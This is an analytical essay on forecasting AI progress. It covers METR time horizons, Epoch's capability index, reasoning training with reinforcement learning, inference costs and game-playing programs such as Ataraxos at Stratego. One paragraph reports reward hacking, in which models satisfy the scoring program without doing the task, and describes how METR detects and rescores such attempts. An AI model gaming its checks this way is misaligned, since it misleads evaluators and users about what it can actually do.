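|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 |

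The starting horizon is almost as uncertain as the growth rate. The fastest trend would take 15 months to reach a working month if the true horizon in February was five hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, but only four months if it was 66 hours. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 adds more time. With b equal to 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so it would reach a working month two doublings later, or about six months at the fastest rate and 13 at the slowest.

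These trends reach 80 per cent success at eight-hour software tasks much earlier than the LEAP panel forecast. Its superforecasters expected that in 2028 and its experts in 2030. On the same assumption about b, an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of 32 hours, which is 1.4 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's. Even the slowest trend would have reached that in November 2026. Either the panel expected progress to slow sharply or its members were picturing messier projects than METR's.

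Reaching a task length of one working month would still not establish that AGI had arrived. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelance contractors, who must learn how a project fits together before changing it. Someone with years of experience on the project might finish a month-long task much faster. A task's length also has to come from its difficulty. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

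METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If models' horizon in some other occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software and grows equally fast, it would reach a working month 6.6 doublings after the software horizon does, which is 19 months at the fastest rate and three and a half years at the slowest. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it would be met only when models can do the last of them. METR's trend is much better evidence about when an Automated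 Coder will arrive, because that milestone requires only software engineering.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study revealed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. At the time, the best estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The trend since 2024 is more than twice as fast, so the argument against early dates is now weaker.

### Objections to the measure

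Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide and why METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original tasks and 2.3 times with the January set. But models have been improving faster than METR can write and time new tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days after February 2026, it would have passed 100 hours by late November, more than six times the 16-hour limit.

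METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The measure therefore leaves out strategic reasoning almost entirely. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when it judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Models also did poorly on the tasks in its November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

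METR responds that horizons can grow equally fast in different kinds of work even if they start from different levels. Records of real work allow a rough check of this claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. By the same calculation, the 80 per cent horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

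Two points are too few to determine a curve, and employees may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the result fits Naam's criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that the 80 per cent horizons people infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would only delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 15 months at the fastest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which is more serious because no fixed delay would then correct the forecast.

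Marcus objects to the 50 per cent threshold because a tool that fails half the time is useless in many jobs. METR replies that 80 per cent horizons are shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It does not report a 99 per cent horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. How much the threshold matters depends on how long it takes to check the model's work. A programmer whose tests expose a bad result within a minute can make good use of a model that succeeds half the time, but a lawyer who has to reread every document to find the error gains much less.

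Marcus also rejects human time as a measure of how hard a task is for an AI, and there is some evidence that he is partly right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose about as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

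The flat stretch does not seem to undermine the fast trend, because most recent growth took place outside it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12. That is 3.6 doublings, each taking about 97 days and all above 30 minutes. However, this calculation uses only two models, one of which has a very wide uncertainty interval.

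The human times themselves are uncertain. METR treats each as an exact number, even when few people finished the task, and Witkin criticises the group of testers as small and unrepresentative. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because people who give up would mostly have been slow. (METR suspects an error in the other direction: its testers lack context, so an expert on the job would probably be faster.)

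Doubling times, however, moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by 2.3 raises the whole line on the chart without changing its slope. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date of a working-month horizon by three and a half months at the fastest rate. The slope could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true trend would be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

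A newer problem is that models sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such attempts automatically, and several people then review them and correct the scores. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a long task, and two succeed honestly, two cheat and two fail. Its success rate is 33 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if METR discards those attempts. On the longest tasks, where there is little other data, this choice can change the horizon substantially, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating cheating as failure seems right for judging what a user would get, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

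### How Epoch combines benchmarks

METR has to find people and time them before it can place a task on its scale. Epoch avoids this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' own scores. Its formula has the same S shape:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link them. For example, a middling model that took an easy test with an old model and a hard test with a new one links the old model to the new one.

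The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is one-twentieth of the distance between them. It isn't a percentage or a fixed amount of useful work, and how much it changes a model's score depends on the benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 136 would score 20 per cent, one at 150 would score 50 per cent, and one at 164 would score 80 per cent.

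| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is weak evidence of a further acceleration, because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. (Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR's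 estimate in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).)

The index confirms that progress sped up in 2024, using tests from many fields instead of one set of software tasks. It is less useful for dating AGI because no ECI score corresponds to human-level ability, whereas METR's hours at least refer to something people do. Extending the ECI trend therefore gives future scores but not the date when AI will reach human level. A single score also hides weaknesses. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer can score 160, the same as a model that is average at both. The index covers only abilities for which benchmarks exist, so it shares METR's bias towards work that is easy to mark.

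### When a benchmark runs out

The S-shaped curve also explains why a benchmark can stop being useful within a year. On the invented benchmark above, a model that improves from 143 to 157 raises its score from 33 to 67 per cent, while the same 14-point improvement from 180 to 194 raises it only from 95 to 99 per cent. On a test with 43 problems, the first improvement adds about 14 correct answers. The second adds between one and two, which luck or a couple of faulty questions could easily hide. Researchers call a benchmark in this condition saturated.

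Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, rose quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent during 2025. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

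The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, published in June 2026 after Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections alone could not plausibly raise a score from 5 per cent to nearly 98, so most of the rise must be real. The rise took only 14 months, and it leaves too little room on Tier 4 to show whether the next model is slightly or far better than Astra at mathematics.

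Saturation also affects combined scores. Once the leading models score near the maximum on most benchmarks, their ECI depends on the few where they still score lower, and a mistake in one of those tests affects the index more. Both METR's horizons and Epoch's index are therefore least precise for the newest models, and forecasters most need precision there to tell whether the trend is continuing.

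## Reasoning training and the faster trend since 2024

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both began to rise faster in 2024, the year OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Companies train these language models to work through intermediate steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If this training caused the acceleration, the date of AGI depends partly on how long it can keep producing gains at the same rate.

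### How companies make a reasoning model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The company then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several worked answers to one problem. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the result with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
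3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here are the advantages for groups of eight answers.

| Correct answers | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
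|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A correct answer is reinforced most strongly when few of the other answers are correct. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems the model already solves occasionally. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because habits such as checking a result or trying a second method become more common if they tend to lead to correct answers.

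The other half of the technique is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so it has to write more to use more computation on a hard problem. Its intermediate results become input for later steps, which lets it divide up a problem or abandon a failed approach. A company can also run the model several times and take the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85 per cent of the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took figures from a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. They show that using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to about 80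 per cent.

OpenAI released early versions of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model that December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and reported that reinforcement learning could work directly on a base model with no human-written solutions to imitate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February. By October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, training for all major general-purpose models included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch now classifies every model released since GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model.

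### A break in April, a first model in September

Epoch AI found the 90 per cent speed-up in its index by analysing 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitting the trend to the 17 that set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it (strictly, an increase of 85 per cent). When Epoch resampled the data to gauge the uncertainty, the later slope ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

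o1 came out five months after this break. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it too ends before o1, by 24 days. Either the April date is misleading or something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

The method explains some of the discrepancy, because it fits two lines that must meet and so spreads any sudden jump over the surrounding months. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day o1 appeared, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024. A method that allows no jump could therefore put the break months before o1 even if o1 had caused the entire change.

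But the non-reasoning models also sped up. In the same data, the best score among them rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, then gained 11 points in the following year. Some of the April break is the end of a flat year after GPT-4. Companies may already have been using more reinforcement learning in models that did not write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

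Epoch also tested for an acceleration more strictly in that report. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated this with more data. On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

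The three measures may not be independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizons could come from how they were measured. This is hard to rule out, but it would not explain why reasoning models scored higher than other models of the same date on the same tests. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact rate than on whether there was a gain.

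### A jump or a faster rate

A one-time jump in scores and a faster rate of improvement look alike for the first few months but lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from Epoch's two trend lines in September 2024 and uses their slopes, 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14.2 for reasoning models. The targets of 170 and 200 are arbitrary, since no score on the index marks AGI.

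| What changed in September 2024 | Index reaches 170 | Index reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | July 2030 | March 2035 |
| Jump of 4.7 points, old rate | October 2029 | mid-2034 |
| No jump, new rate | spring 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Jump and new rate | January 2027 | early 2029 |

The jump alone brings every target date forward by about nine months. The faster rate more than halves the wait, which brings the nearer date forward by over three years and the further one by almost six.

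Two years of results now make it possible to reject the idea that reasoning training gave AI a single boost that companies would soon use up, though that was a reasonable doubt when o1 was new. If the index had jumped once and then risen at its old rate, it would have stood at about 150 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, slightly above the reasoning line.

The faster rate could still be temporary. If it lasted until the index reached 170 in January 2027 and then fell back to 6.4 points a year, the index would reach 200 in September 2031, about two and a half years later than if the fast rate continued. Whether the rate falls depends on what reasoning training does to a model and how much it costs.

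### New ability, or easier access to old ability

Reasoning training may only make a model more likely to use methods it already had. If so, the gains should run out once the model reliably finds every answer its base model could have found by luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving base models and their reasoning-trained versions many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

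An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 2 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After training, it solves A in 60 per cent and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 30 per cent and the base model's is 1.5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99 per cent chance of solving A and a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model almost certainly solves A but still fails B. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

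Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The trained versions solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but success within 256 attempts fell.

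Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's working on 25 very hard problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. Base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce them. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

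A possible reason, based on the table of advantages, is that the algorithm has nothing to reward if all eight attempts fail, so it works mainly on problems the model can already sometimes solve. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from eight to 32 helped only slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Plausibly, after learning to solve easier problems, the model may succeed once in eight attempts at a problem it always failed before, which gives the algorithm something to reinforce. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many times it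 tried.

Yue and colleagues say their conclusion applies to current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that more reinforcement learning has let models do things that no amount of extra computation per answer had allowed, and gives many of METR's tasks as examples.

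For long tasks the distinction may matter less than it seems. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a 0.5 per cent chance of completing 50 steps in a row. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 60 per cent. One could call that better access to an old ability, since the model already knew how to do every step, but it makes the model usable for tasks it almost always failed before. The base model's rare successes also have little practical value unless something can pick them out from hundreds of failures. The study remains good evidence that short training runs on small models reach a limit, but it is poor evidence that the leading companies have reached one, because they also improve their base models and can distil one generation's solutions into the next.

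### Collapse on hard puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, seemed to reveal a more basic limit. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles and made each one gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point their written reasoning also got shorter, although they had room for more, and giving them the solution method did not help.

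Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that much of the collapse came from the test. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and the models had to write out every one. At about ten tokens a move, the full list would take roughly 330,000 tokens, several times the models' limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models could write it.

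The impossible puzzles clearly should not have counted. The length limit explains less of the failure, because models were already failing at ten disks, where all 1,023 moves would have fitted within it. But a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has only a 36 per cent chance of making 1,023 moves without a mistake. A sudden collapse in the score can therefore come from a small, constant error rate, and does not show that the model has stopped reasoning. The finding that models wrote less as puzzles became harder is more troubling, since extra working was supposed to help most on hard puzzles.

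Two results from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, contradict the broad conclusion many readers drew, that reasoning models break down on anything much harder than a school exercise. These results don't show that a current model could recite 32,767 moves without an error, but few jobs require that, and a person who had to do it would also write a program.

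### Beyond checkable answers

Mathematics and programming suit this training because a program can check the answers. Epoch's April report warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in those subjects, so work that is harder to check may not have improved as fast.

The fourth measure in that report, WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A program can mark the answers, so being easy to check is not enough for progress on a task to accelerate. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate change.

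Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. In October 2025, when all major models already had reasoning training, Bengio and colleagues reported success rates below 40 per cent on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. In METR's tests in autumn 2026, models were still weak at tasks that call for judgement. These results show that ability was low, but it can rise quickly. Yue and colleagues tested whether training carried over to unfamiliar problems, but both the training set and the "out-of-domain" test were mathematics. A more useful experiment would train one of two identical models on checkable problems, then compare how well both do a task such as negotiating a contract.

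Epoch says that companies have also put much of their effort since o1 and its successor o3 into extending reinforcement learning to other subjects. Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, thinks the training still improves only abilities that a company can check and cares enough about to train heavily. If so, benchmark scores are a weaker guide to the rest of a model's abilities than they were before reasoning models. This matters more for forecasts of AGI as LEAP defines it than for forecasts of an Automated Coder.

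### Whether rising costs must end the fast period

Ord's main argument for a slowdown concerns computation. On the chart that showed how o1 gained from longer answers, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to about 66 per cent. He treats this slope as half that of the gain from longer answers. An improvement that takes 100 times as much computation per answer would then take 100², or 10,000, times as much training. (Read strictly, the figures give about 4,300 times, which is still a poor return.)

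Companies could afford such increases at first because they were spending very little on reinforcement learning. Suppose it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then raises the total cost by 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82 per cent, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. In February 2026 Ord estimated that about one tenfold increase remained before the two stages cost the same, and that companies could pay for one more after that.

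After that, in his view, most further gains would have to come from longer answers, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour.

| Model | Cheaper task length | Near its limit |
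|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour (45-minute tasks) | $120 an hour (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour (1.5-hour tasks) |

At its limit, o3 would therefore cost about $525 for a task that a person does for $180, and would fail half the time. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. Even so, if each new record on a time-horizon chart costs more per hour, the chart would overstate how soon employers could use the models.

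Epoch replies that high launch prices do not last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025, while a newer model in December took five million, at about a third of the cost. At Epoch's rates, o3's $350 an hour would fall below the human wage in six to eight months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped remarkably fast, although it agrees with Ord that much of the progress at the top came from more expensive models.

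On these figures, cost delays the use of a new ability but doesn't prevent it. The delay grows if launch prices rise faster than wages, and each further tenfold rise would add 12 to 17 months. Epoch accepts that prices may start to fall more slowly, since there may be a limit to how small a capable model can be. It also accepts that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* adds that a chip shortage could raise the price of the best models while cheaper ones continue to improve.

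Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now use more computation partly because they complete larger tasks, just as a person costs eight times as much for eight hours' work as for one. This weakens any argument based on total cost. But Ord's hourly figures already divide cost by the length of the task, so they are still evidence of rising costs if METR's price estimates were sound.

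Epoch's doubts about the 10,000-fold figure seem stronger. Ord took it from a chart with few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and companies may no longer use the same training algorithms. In one study Epoch cites, a better training algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make extra training about as productive as longer answers. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have managed this with their largest models.

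Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, so the linear trend of the past two years does not yet contradict his forecast. If Epoch's reasoning trend continues, the index will be at about 184 at the end of 2027. If progress slows in January to the rate of the non-reasoning models, it will be at about 176. Epoch's 90 per cent range for the start of 2027 is already ten points wide, so one disappointing model would not be enough to distinguish between these two scenarios.

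## Strategic reasoning measured in games

Reasoning training works best when a program can check the answer, and a program can easily check who won a game. Most of the evidence about strategic reasoning comes from games, because METR's tasks involve very little of it.

Much of that evidence concerns programs built for a single game, which have been beating champions since 1997. General-purpose language models, which read the rules and play without practice, have a shorter and more mixed record.

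### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand but still involves bluffing. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and neither sees the card that is left. Alice acts first and can bet one more chip or check, which means betting nothing. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by matching her chip, in which case the higher card wins. If she checks, Bob can check too, and the higher card wins the two chips in the pot. He can also bet, and then Alice must fold or call.

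Alice wants to bet when she holds the king. But if she bets only with the king, Bob will always fold his queen and she will win no extra chips. So she must sometimes bet with the jack, which wins only if Bob folds.

How often Alice should bluff depends on Bob's choice when he holds the queen. Folding loses him one chip. Calling wins him two chips if Alice has the jack and loses him two if she has the king. If *q* is the chance that her bet is a bluff, calling wins him 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) chips on average. That equals −1, the same as folding, when *q* is one quarter, so Alice should make one bluff for every three bets with the king. If she bluffs less, Bob should always fold the queen, and if she bluffs more, he should always call with it.

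Bob also has to call at a rate that makes bluffing and checking equally good for Alice when she holds the jack. If she checks, she loses one chip. If she bluffs, she loses two chips to a king, and against a queen she wins one if Bob folds or loses two if he calls. Her average loss is the same either way when Bob calls with his queen one time in three.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Kuhn poker has many, all with the same average result. In one of them, Alice always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three. With the queen she checks, then calls two times in three if Bob bets. Bob always bets or calls with the king. With the queen he never bets, but calls a bet one time in three. With the jack he folds to a bet, but after a check he bluffs one time in three.

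| Alice's card | Bob's card | Alice's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 |

The six deals are equally likely, so Alice loses 1/18 of a chip per deal on average, even though she makes no mistakes. Acting first is a disadvantage here because Bob sees her decision before he makes his.

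If Alice stops bluffing and changes nothing else, she still loses 1/18 of a chip as long as Bob keeps to the equilibrium. But if Bob notices and folds every queen when she bets, her loss doubles to 1/9.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of problem with chess, where a player needs only to find the move that leads to the best position. Whether Alice should bluff with a jack depends on how often she would have bet with a king. In a larger game, every decision depends on what the player would have done in situations that never arose.

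### Programs built for a single game

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, a French news article from 2026, lists landmarks in game-playing AI. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016. Libratus beat four leading poker players in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat leading players in six-player games. Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a planning program to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It finished in the top 10 per cent of an online league, which its creator described as human-level play.

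The poker programs handled hidden cards by considering every hand an opponent might hold. This was feasible because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but the computation required grows with the number of possibilities. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, without searching through future moves. But DeepNash never dominated the best human players, and reproducing its training would cost several million dollars.

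### How Ataraxos won at Stratego

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, starts with only the rules and learns by playing itself. After each batch of games, it raises the probability of moves that led to wins. In games with hidden information, this method tends to cycle through the same strategies. When one copy bluffs more, the other learns to call more. Bluffing then becomes unprofitable, so the first copy stops and the second no longer needs to call.

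The researchers damped these cycles with a penalty that pulled the program's play towards random choice, and they limited how much each update could change its play. Both the penalty and the updates were large at the start of training and shrank together. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable and stopped learning. The full training run took 163 million games.

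A separate network learns to infer the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. Every practice game records the true ranks, so the network can learn which ranks usually go with which visible moves. During a match, it generates many plausible arrangements, with likelier ones appearing more often.

Before each move, Ataraxos tries its options in these imagined arrangements. It plays both sides forward for up to 40 moves, estimates who is winning, and averages the estimates for each option. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the better options and picks a move at random using the new probabilities. The 1,000 simulated continuations take a little over a second, less time than a human player takes.

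Training used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week and four more for four days, or about 3,070 chip-hours. Clubic puts the cost at under $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew four and lost one. If the two were evenly matched, Ataraxos would do at least this well in only about one in 3,900 series. That figure assumes the games were independent, but they weren't, because Niemeijer kept adjusting his play, knowing that Ataraxos would not adjust in return. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the researchers' archive of the games, the three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for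 the program.

One opponent is a small sample, even if he is the best. Attendees at that summer's world championship played 40 more games against Ataraxos and won two. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that *Nature* published the paper on 30 September 2026, so the result that made news in autumn 2026 came from a match played 14 months earlier.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to train separate programs for three other games. Their program for a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side beat three players who had each been world champion twice. Their programs for the co-operative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu* beat the best earlier programs. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used a different method to build the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board.

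The method needs a fast, accurate simulator of the game. Zewe suggests business negotiation as a future use, but nobody can run 163 million practice negotiations with realistic clients. Mastering Stratego is therefore weak evidence of when AI will match good negotiators, which it must do to meet the LEAP panel's definition of AGI.

### Language models in games they have never seen

A language model that plays poker well may simply have read a lot about poker. To avoid this problem, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, use a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards, a family that includes Kuhn poker. They tried 12,351 random designs and kept 2,000, rejecting any that ran too long, strongly favoured one seat or contained too many rules that rarely took effect. They then chose 50 of these that differed from each other as much as possible.

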